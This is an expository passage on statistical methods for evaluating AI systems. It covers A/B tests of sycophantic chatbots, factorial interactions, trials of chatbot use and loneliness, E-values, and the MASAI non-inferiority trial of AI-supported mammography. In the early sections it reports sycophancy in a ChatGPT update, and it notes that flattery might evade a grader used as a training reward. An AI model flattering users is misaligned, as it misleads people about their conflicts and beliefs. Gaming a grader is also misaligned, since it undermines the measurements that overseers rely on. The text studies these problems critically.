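An A/B test that measured only the outcomes in the last two rows would favour the sycophantic chatbot. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

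The experiments have no neutral arm because test readers often took neutral replies as approval. Each effect is therefore the difference between endorsement and criticism, and part of it may come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live chat, participants discussed their own conflicts, and nobody knows who was at fault in them, so feeling more in the right was not necessarily a mistake. All four outcomes in the table are participants' own ratings after a single session, not records of what they did afterward.

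Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up at an above-average rate. This comparison is observational, so the topic or the type of user could explain some of the difference.

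### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. In particular, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. When the effect of one change depends on whether another is present, statisticians speak of an interaction. A factorial design can measure it by testing every combination. Here is an invented example with two changes, showing the share of sycophantic replies:

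| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without thumbs signal | 5% | 6% |
| With thumbs signal | 6% | 12% |

Testing each change alone would show a 1-point rise, which a company might tolerate. If the effects were additive, both changes together would give 7%. The actual figure is 12%, so the interaction adds 5 points.

The design is efficient for main effects because every user contributes to each estimate. The main effect of the thumbs signal is its average effect across the two kinds of memory. With N users in four equal groups and an outcome with standard deviation σ, estimating it means comparing one half of the sample with the other, so the standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the signal's effect with the new memory minus its effect with the old. It combines four averages, each from a quarter of the users, so its squared standard error is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N and its standard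 error is 4σ/√N. This is twice as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size as a main effect takes four times as many users. For an outcome that occurs about 7% of the time, detecting a 2-point main effect takes about 5,100 users in total, and detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 20,400. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes sixteen times as many users as detecting the main effect.

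Interactions are usually smaller than main effects, so tests often miss them. The 5-point interaction in the table is an exception, and 3,300 users would be enough to detect it if sycophancy were measured in all four groups. Studies 2a and 2b by Cheng and colleagues were real two-by-two designs, and 2a combined sycophancy with a warm or a machine-like style. The researchers found no significant interaction on willingness to repair the relationship and concluded that changing the style is unlikely to work as a remedy. Judging by the published intervals, the study had 80% power only for interactions of at least about 0.6 points. Style could therefore have changed the 1.34-point effect by a third without the study reliably detecting it.

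Full factorial designs become impractical for model updates. Ten changes have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own training run. A smaller design needs only 11 runs, one for the combined model and one for each of ten versions that leave out a single change. OpenAI did test the combined model, HH. The interaction may explain why tests of the individual changes did not reveal the sycophancy, but the final test missed it because none of the metrics measured sycophancy.

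### Time, peeking and influence between users

Live tests are also short. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Participants in their workshop said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve at that rate, a seven-day test would measure only about 15% of the eventual effect, and would need about 45 times as many users to detect it as a test that measured the full effect. Novelty can instead make a short test overstate the effect. At Pinterest, adding notification badges first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

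Memory further delays some of a chatbot's effects, because information about a user builds up over weeks of conversation. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A one-week test would show little of what memory contributes. Short tests also over-represent heavy users, who are the most likely to use the product during the test.

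A/B test dashboards make it tempting to check results every day, but each look is another chance of a false positive. If two versions are identical, a team that checks for significance daily for a week and stops at the first significant result will find a "difference" about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The team can wait for the planned end date or use a stricter threshold at every look, about 1.3% for seven looks. Early stopping also exaggerates effects, because tests tend to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. It makes more sense to look early for harm, where a false alarm only causes a delay.

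Finally, one user's behaviour can affect another's. A few people who get an oddly flattering chatbot may each assume it is a quirk of their own conversation. When everyone has it, they discuss it with each other, as ChatGPT's users did within a day or two of the release. A small test cannot measure a reaction that depends on most people having the product. Releasing an update to one country at a time would capture more of that reaction, but it leaves few units to compare.

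### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily in training. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent. The company still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

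The clearest technical change is that OpenAI now measures sycophancy during live tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell by 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The similar results suggest that the offline score is a reasonable guide to real conversations. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced these measurements, some of the fall may come from flattery that the grader misses.

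Outside tests reduce that worry. The October 2026 Digital Trends article *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study by researchers in New York and London that found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. It also cites work by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce that found a later model less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. OpenAI has also begun replaying past conversations with new models to forecast their behaviour before release.

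### Predicting long-run effects from short tests

Platforms with longer experience of A/B tests find that short-term and long-term results usually agree. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. When Facebook switched off quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may have a similar effect, since it and clickbait are both pleasing at first, but no company has published a comparable long-run test of a sycophantic chatbot.

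Companies can use past experiments to learn which early metrics predict later ones, but a simple comparison of early and late effects is biased. If one arm happens to contain more keen users, its early and late results will both be higher, and the early and late effects will look related even when the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. The workshop's participants preferred this kind of evidence to correlations among ordinary users, though few platforms have enough long experiments to rely on it.

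AI companies are now building such links for their models' output. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a talk by a Netflix speaker at a Stanford conference in April 2026. The speaker described using AI graders to score qualities such as tone and factual accuracy in promotional material, and then estimating how those qualities affect engagement and long-term retention.

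*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tests a way to predict the result of an A/B test before any user sees the new model. A classifier scores a model's replies in 4,832 fixed test cases by how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to past experiments then turns the difference between two models into a predicted change in engagement over seven days. The researchers applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Live tests found a significant effect in 68 of them. The formula predicted 58 of these correctly and none in the wrong direction, but it also predicted 17 effects that the live tests did not confirm. The classifier alone predicted 24 of the 68 correctly and 31 in the wrong direction. Most of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability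 levels. The formula had no clear advantage over the classifier for models of the same level, which teams compare most often.

Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not welfare and that their score should never be the basis for a launch decision. They point out that a user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. HH brought people back more often, so an accurate predictor of engagement would have favored it too.

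## Chatbot use and loneliness

OpenAI's product tests showed that people came back to a flattering chatbot, but not whether it was good for them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI that measured well-being directly. The version of ChatGPT that people were randomly assigned made no significant difference to their loneliness or to three related outcomes. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot, whichever version they had, did worse on all four, but this comparison was not randomised.

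### The trial

Participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that expressed more emotion. They also randomly assigned each participant to have open-ended conversations, personal ones (with prompts such as what the participant felt grateful for), or non-personal ones (with prompts such as how history shaped technology). This factorial design has nine groups of about 109 people. The final sample of 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

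Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts daily life). The table shows estimates, with standard errors in brackets, from a model that accounts for each person answering several times. It compares voice with text, and each of the two kinds of set topic with open-ended conversation.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Personal topics | Non-personal topics | One standard deviation more daily use |
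|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.02 (0.02) | +0.02 (0.02) | +0.03 (0.02) | +0.03 (0.01) |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | +0.01 (0.03) | +0.01 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.01) |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.01 (0.03) | +0.03 (0.01) |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.01 (0.01) | −0.01 (0.01) | −0.02 (0.01) | +0.01 (0.01) | +0.02 (0.01) |

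Only the results in the last column are significant. The paper's first version, from March 2025, nevertheless reported that both voices left people less lonely than text did (P = 0.005 and P = 0.02). Those P values came from a second model, whose tables list 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom. This is consistent with treating 4,905 weekly answers, five per person, as if they came from 4,905 different people. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

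Both models also adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot. People assigned to the engaging voice talked with it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so time spent is partly a result of the assignment. Adjusting for it can bias the comparison, because people who talk for six minutes by text may differ from those who talk for six minutes by voice. Comparing the assigned groups without this adjustment would avoid the problem.

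### What the trial could detect

With about 327 people per mode, the difference between two modes has a standard error of √(2/327), or 0.078 standard deviations. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, about 0.22 standard deviations or 0.17 points on the loneliness scale. Loneliness at the start accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in later answers, so adjusting for it roughly halves the minimum detectable effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Without adjustment, the minimum detectable effect between two of the nine small groups is 0.38 standard deviations.

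The link between use and loneliness is weaker than any of these. A person whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness, or about 0.04 standard deviations. This association was statistically significant because its slope was estimated from all 981 people, which makes it more precise than a difference between two groups of 327. The trial could therefore have missed effects of voice or topic twice as large as the association with use.

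The trial had no arm without a chatbot, so it can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another, but not whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it. Across the whole sample, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week and time with other people also fell, but as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the season, the holidays or simply taking part in a study could explain both changes.

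The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. After randomisation, the researchers removed anyone who missed three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session or did not keep to the assigned mode. If voice put off different kinds of people than text did, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. An intention-to-treat analysis would have avoided this, though it would have needed answers from people who had stopped replying.

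### Why heavier users were lonelier

Participants were randomly assigned a mode and a topic but chose how long to talk. Their average use ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. Comparing heavy users with light ones is therefore observational and open to confounding, even though the data come from a randomized trial.

Chatbot use may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with others. Lonely people may also talk to a chatbot for longer because they have fewer people to talk to. Something else may also cause both heavy use and loneliness. For example, somebody who has just lost a job has more free hours and fewer colleagues, and could appear in the data as a heavy user who was becoming lonelier.

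Loneliness rose steadily with use, but a confounder that increases steadily with use would produce the same dose-response pattern, which is often taken as a sign of cause and effect. If each extra evening alone adds a few minutes of chatting and a little loneliness, the two will rise together even if chatting has no effect on loneliness.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which removes much of the second explanation but not all of it. Some people became lonelier during the month and may have used the chatbot more as a result. The starting score is also an imperfect measure. Suppose that 85% of the variation in scores reflects real loneliness, and that use has a correlation of 0.3 with real loneliness but no effect on it. After adjustment for the starting score, heavier users would still look lonelier by about 0.045 standard deviations for each standard deviation of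 use, which is as large as the association in the trial. A correlation of 0.3 is fairly strong, so measurement error may explain only part of the result.

The first version of the paper put this finding under the heading "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness", a stronger claim than the design supports. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT team, calls the link a correlation. It also describes a parallel study in which OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. Emotional conversations were rare, and made up a large share of use only for a small group among the heaviest users of the voice mode, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

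Emotional use is concentrated in so few people that a trial of general users could miss its effects. If heavy emotional use made 1% of users lonelier by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, average loneliness would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. A trial would need about 157,000 people per arm to detect that, so a study of vulnerable users would have to recruit them specifically.

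Following the same people for longer helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and the paper suggests this is because users had less contact with other people. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey, and the correction for dropout depends on a model of who responds again. People also start or stop using a companion for reasons that directly affect their well-being, such as a new relationship.

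### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

One kind of sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce a study's result. A popular version is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose heavy chatbot users were 1.5 times as likely to be lonely as light users. To fully account for this association, a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both heavy use and loneliness by a risk ratio of at least about 2.4 each (1.5 + √0.75), beyond whatever the study already adjusted for.

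The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. If the confounder is associated with use by a ratio a and with loneliness by a ratio b, it can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b both equal to E and the whole expression equal to RR gives the E-value. But the two ratios can differ. A confounder with ratios of 4 and 1.8 could also explain a risk ratio of 1.5, even though 1.8 is well below the E-value of 2.4.

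For a survey from November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion or friend. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that, after adjustment for other factors, their odds of high loneliness were about 70% higher than those of the other respondents. High loneliness is common at this age, so the odds ratio of 1.7 overstates the risk ratio. If 25% of the other respondents were highly lonely, about 36% of companion users would be. That gives a risk ratio of 1.45 and an E-value of about 2.25. Using the odds ratio in place of the risk ratio would give an E-value of 2.8.

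An E-value is more useful when researchers compare it with the effects of known factors. In the survey, 32% of people with the weakest in-person friendships had high loneliness, compared with 21% of those with the strongest, a ratio of about 1.5. By the formula for maximum bias, a confounder with that effect on loneliness would have to be about ten times as common among companion users as among others to explain the result on its own. Earlier loneliness is a much more plausible explanation. Suppose it makes present loneliness five times as likely, and that 40% of companion users and 20% of the others had been lonely before they tried a companion. The risk ratio would then be about 1.44 even if AI had no effect.

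Critics of the E-value, among them the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, object that it adds no information because it is the risk ratio on another scale. A careful study and a careless one with the same risk ratio get the same E-value, and nobody has a principled threshold for calling an E-value reassuring. The calculation also treats confounding as coming from one factor, although several modest ones can act together. The E-value doesn't account for other kinds of bias either, so a large one would not settle two problems with the Gallup survey. The survey used non-probability samples in 14 of its 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), and its researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to chatbots or the reverse.

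These objections are strongest against an E-value reported on its own. A small E-value is still informative because it shows that the result is fragile. A standard approximation converts the association in the MIT and OpenAI trial to a risk ratio of about 1.04 for each standard deviation of use, which gives an E-value of about 1.25. Almost any omitted factor linked to both free time and loneliness could be that strong.

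### Random assignment as an instrument

Even when people choose how much to use a chatbot, a trial can sometimes estimate the effect of use. Researchers need an instrumental variable, which is something random that changes how much people use the chatbot and affects the outcome in no other way. In Chen and colleagues' trial at the hospital in Sichuan, it was the random offer of a link. As in that trial, the estimate is the effect of the assignment on the outcome divided by its effect on use.

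The method requires random assignment that noticeably changes chatbot use and affects the outcome only through that use (the exclusion restriction). The assignment also shouldn't lead some people to use the chatbot more and others less. Even then, the result may not hold for people who would have talked to it for half an hour a day regardless of their assignment.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the engaging voice added about 1.8 minutes of use a day compared with text. If it also lowered loneliness by 0.02 points, the estimate in the table, the effect would be about 0.011 points less loneliness per extra daily minute (−0.02 / 1.8), the opposite direction from the correlation. This is only an illustration, because the table's estimate already adjusts for use. The 95% interval, from −0.033 to +0.011, includes zero.

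The exclusion restriction almost certainly fails, which is a bigger problem than imprecision. A voice could affect loneliness in ways other than making people talk for longer. The text version gave empathetic replies in 47% of its messages on average, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. If tone alone changed loneliness by 0.02 points, the calculation would count the whole change as an effect of minutes. Because it divides by a difference of only 1.8 minutes, this error would grow to 0.11 points for ten extra minutes.

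A better instrument would change the amount of use without changing the chatbot. Researchers could ask a random half of participants to talk for at least 20 minutes a day and the other half for at least five, with the same mode and topics in both groups. Some people in the first group would probably tire of the task and drop out, so researchers would need to examine attrition as carefully as the estimate.

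### Trials that randomise more than the mode

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a later trial, assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. With about 92 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 0.41 standard deviations without adjustment for starting scores, so the trial provides little evidence about moderate effects. Word games were also more habit-forming than the companion four weeks later.

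In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how warm a chatbot was, rather than how long people used it. The team, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, sampled to match the census, talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

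Warmth was randomly assigned, so its dose-response curve is free of the confounding that affects minutes of use. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked with a moderately friendly model and were lower with the friendliest one. In the first session, people rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A company that collected ratings after one conversation, as in the side-by-side comparisons used to train chatbots, would have overestimated how much people like warmth in the long run. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendlier models.

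Compared with the colder models, the friendlier ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which includes loneliness, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects of warmth over a month. The minimum detectable effect for emotional health was about 0.07 standard deviations, so the null result is far more informative than the one from the Replika trial. People who discussed personal matters ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics.

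Every arm of that trial used a chatbot, so Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of a month of AI use by comparing the trial's participants with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation. They recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomise people between them, so the comparison is observational. They report that a month of political conversations improved emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate is far from the middle of that interval, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint.

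Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closest to the missing no-AI arm. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (P = 0.028). That group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help instead of a chatbot. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

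The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than planned, with a standard error of about 0.045, but a true effect of 0.10 would still reach significance only about 60% of the time. The P-value is also close enough to 5% that choices in the analysis could affect whether the result is significant. The registered plan was to compare scores at the end of the two weeks, but the published estimate uses all the surveys. Zhao and colleagues report that a version of the planned analysis, reweighted for dropout, gave a similar effect.

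Dropout is the most serious threat to the result. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day control group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. A sensitivity analysis estimated the effect of the further 11.6% of the control group needed to match the two-week group's completion rate. If those people had become less lonely than the ones who stayed, the control group's measured average loneliness would be too high. To explain the whole effect, they would need to have improved by about 0.74 standard deviations more than those who stayed, which is unlikely. However, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

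About 81% of the two-week group's finishers gave up AI completely. Dividing the effect by that share, with assignment as the instrument, gives 0.12 standard deviations. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because someone who sent a single message on the tenth day counts as non-compliant despite going without AI for most of the period. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and their expectations may have influenced the loneliness they reported. The control group's one-day abstention was meant to reduce this problem, but it is a much weaker experience than two weeks without AI.

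The trial provides some evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier. The evidence that each extra minute does harm is weaker, because heavy users benefited no more from stopping than lighter users did. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Neither comparison was randomised, since participants chose when to open an account and how much to use it.

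## The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening

Many safety claims about AI are claims that a new system is no worse than what it replaces. A non-inferiority trial can establish this, but merely finding no significant difference cannot. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with AI support or by two radiologists without it. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for "no worse".

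### Design

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial tried to reduce radiologists' workload. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on the suspicious areas.

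The hospital's image archive assigned each woman to a group at random after the X-ray, so neither she nor the staff taking the images knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, because the AI's score was part of what the trial tested. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so radiologists who were keen on AI could not choose the AI group. Anyone eligible for screening could take part, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

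A screening programme cannot count the cancers it misses at the time of screening. Some are diagnosed later as interval cancers, along with tumours that have grown since the screening. Randomisation makes the new tumours about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancers should come from how the mammograms were read. The number of cancers found at screening is less informative, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

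Interval cancer is still a surrogate metric. Lång told Bloomberg that researchers use it because deaths from breast cancer take so long to count (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, The Straits Times). Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

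### How to show "no worse"

An ordinary trial starts from the hypothesis that two treatments are equally good and looks for evidence against it. A non-inferiority trial starts from the hypothesis that the new treatment is unacceptably worse. MASAI's researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, so with the rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the control group as the ratio, the hypotheses were

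H₀: ratio ≥ 1.2 (unacceptably worse)

H₁: ratio < 1.2 (no worse, within the margin)

The trial rejects H₀ if the whole confidence interval lies below 1.2. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes the same rule for clinical trials in general. A small trial has a wide interval and will probably fail, so a lack of data counts against the new treatment. The possible results, with invented intervals except for MASAI's, look like this:

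| 95% interval for the ratio | No worse (below 1.2)? | Better (below 1)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | Yes | No |
| 0.75 to 1.35 | Not shown | No |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | Yes | No, significantly worse |
| 1.25 to 1.60 | No, unacceptably worse | No |

In the fourth row, the new treatment is definitely worse than the old one, by an amount the researchers decided in advance to accept. Readers therefore need to know the margin to interpret the word "non-inferior".

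Equivalence testing adds a limit on the other side, so the interval has to lie between two margins. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used it to check a technique that speeds up a language model by letting a smaller model draft its text. Scores on safety and general ability counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 3 percentage points, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. But if a model fails 1% of safety prompts, a 3-point margin allows its failure rate to nearly quadruple.

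### Results

The main results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The counts of interval cancers and false alarms are calculated from the published figures.

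| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The confidence interval is wide because there were only 175 interval cancers, and the other 105,740 women add almost nothing to its precision. The log ratio is −0.129, and its standard error is about √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.151. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.426 and 0.168, which convert back to 0.65 and 1.18.

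The upper limit is below 1.2, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. Two more interval cancers in the AI group, 84 instead of 82, would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported reading was better. The published P-value of 0.41 is for that comparison. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), had separately defined superiority as a rate that was "statistically and clinically significantly lower". The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nevertheless wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. The best estimate is a 12% fall, but the data are also compatible with an 18% rise.

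Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI (P = 0.031), but this is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced only after the two years of follow-up, and some might never have surfaced. Sensitivity would still have been about 78% if AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers.

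The clearest gain was in workload. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms.

### Why the trial had to be so large

Fewer than two women in a thousand had an interval cancer, so a 20% increase would mean only about 0.35 more cases per 1,000 women. If AI-supported reading were exactly as good as standard reading, a trial would need more than 200,000 women per group for 80% power, based on the power formula with the margin in place of the difference to be detected. Under the same assumption, MASAI, with about 53,000 women per group, would have had roughly a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority.

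Lång and colleagues nevertheless expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. At the control group's rate of interval cancers, the trial would have that much power only if AI lowered the rate by about a quarter, so the plan seems to have relied on AI being better. Detecting a 12% fall would take about 580,000 women per group. England has since launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

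### Who chooses the margin

Statistics cannot determine how many extra cancers are acceptable. MASAI's researchers chose a margin of 20% by weighing interval cancers against workload, and registered it three days before recruitment began. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises the stricter principles that drug regulators use. The margin should preserve part of the existing treatment's benefit, typically at least half, and should not exceed the largest clinically acceptable loss.

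A rough version of the first principle applies to MASAI, where the benefit at stake is that of the second reader. Lång and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. Even if all of those would otherwise have become interval cancers, a margin of 0.35 per 1,000 would allow the loss of 80% of the second reader's benefit. Preserving half would require a margin of 0.22 per 1,000, or about 12% more interval cancers, which MASAI's upper limit of 18% would not have met. The counterargument is that saving radiologists' time also has value, especially where there are too few to read every mammogram twice.

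An earlier safety check was much more lenient. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. They expected standard reading to find about 5. The rate in the AI group was 6.1, well above the limit, but a system that found a third fewer cancers than standard reading could also have passed.

A margin set in percentage points can also become looser during a trial. Suppose researchers expect 10% of patients to have a complication and accept a rise of 2 percentage points. If only 5% of the control group have one, the same 2 points allow a 40% increase instead of 20%. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* found that almost a quarter of analyses with such margins changed result when the margin was recalculated. MASAI avoided the problem by defining its margin as a ratio.

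### How careless conduct favours "no worse"

Mistakes that make the two groups more alike hide harm in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in a trial meant to show a benefit they hide the benefit, which gives researchers a strong reason to avoid them. Suppose AI-supported reading truly caused 30% more interval cancers, but radiologists cautiously gave half of the women in the AI group the standard double reading. The measured ratio of interval cancer rates would be 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.15, and researchers running a large enough trial would conclude that an unacceptable system was non-inferior.

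Intention-to-treat analysis does not solve this, because it counts those women in the AI group. Researchers can also analyse only the women who received their assigned reading, but that may bring back confounding, since radiologists may have chosen riskier women for a second reading. The conclusion is more convincing if both analyses agree. In MASAI, the software failed to score 0.8% of the AI group's mammograms in the first 80,000 women, which is too few to matter much.

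Poor performance in the control group also makes a new system look good. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists this among the reasons for caution as a problem of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a real difference. If MASAI's radiologists had read the control group's images less carefully because they knew that AI was not being tested on them, AI-supported reading would have looked better than it was. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, but the design could not rule it out because the radiologists knew which group they were reading.

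### Other software, other populations and later versions

MASAI tested one version of one program on one manufacturer's machines. All the images went to a single reading unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Less experienced radiologists might rely more on a low risk score. Other trials have used AI differently, with ScreenTrustCAD replacing one of two radiologists and the Korean study AI-STREAM assisting a single one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled the cancer detection rates from MASAI and these two studies but advises against using the result because the studies addressed different questions.

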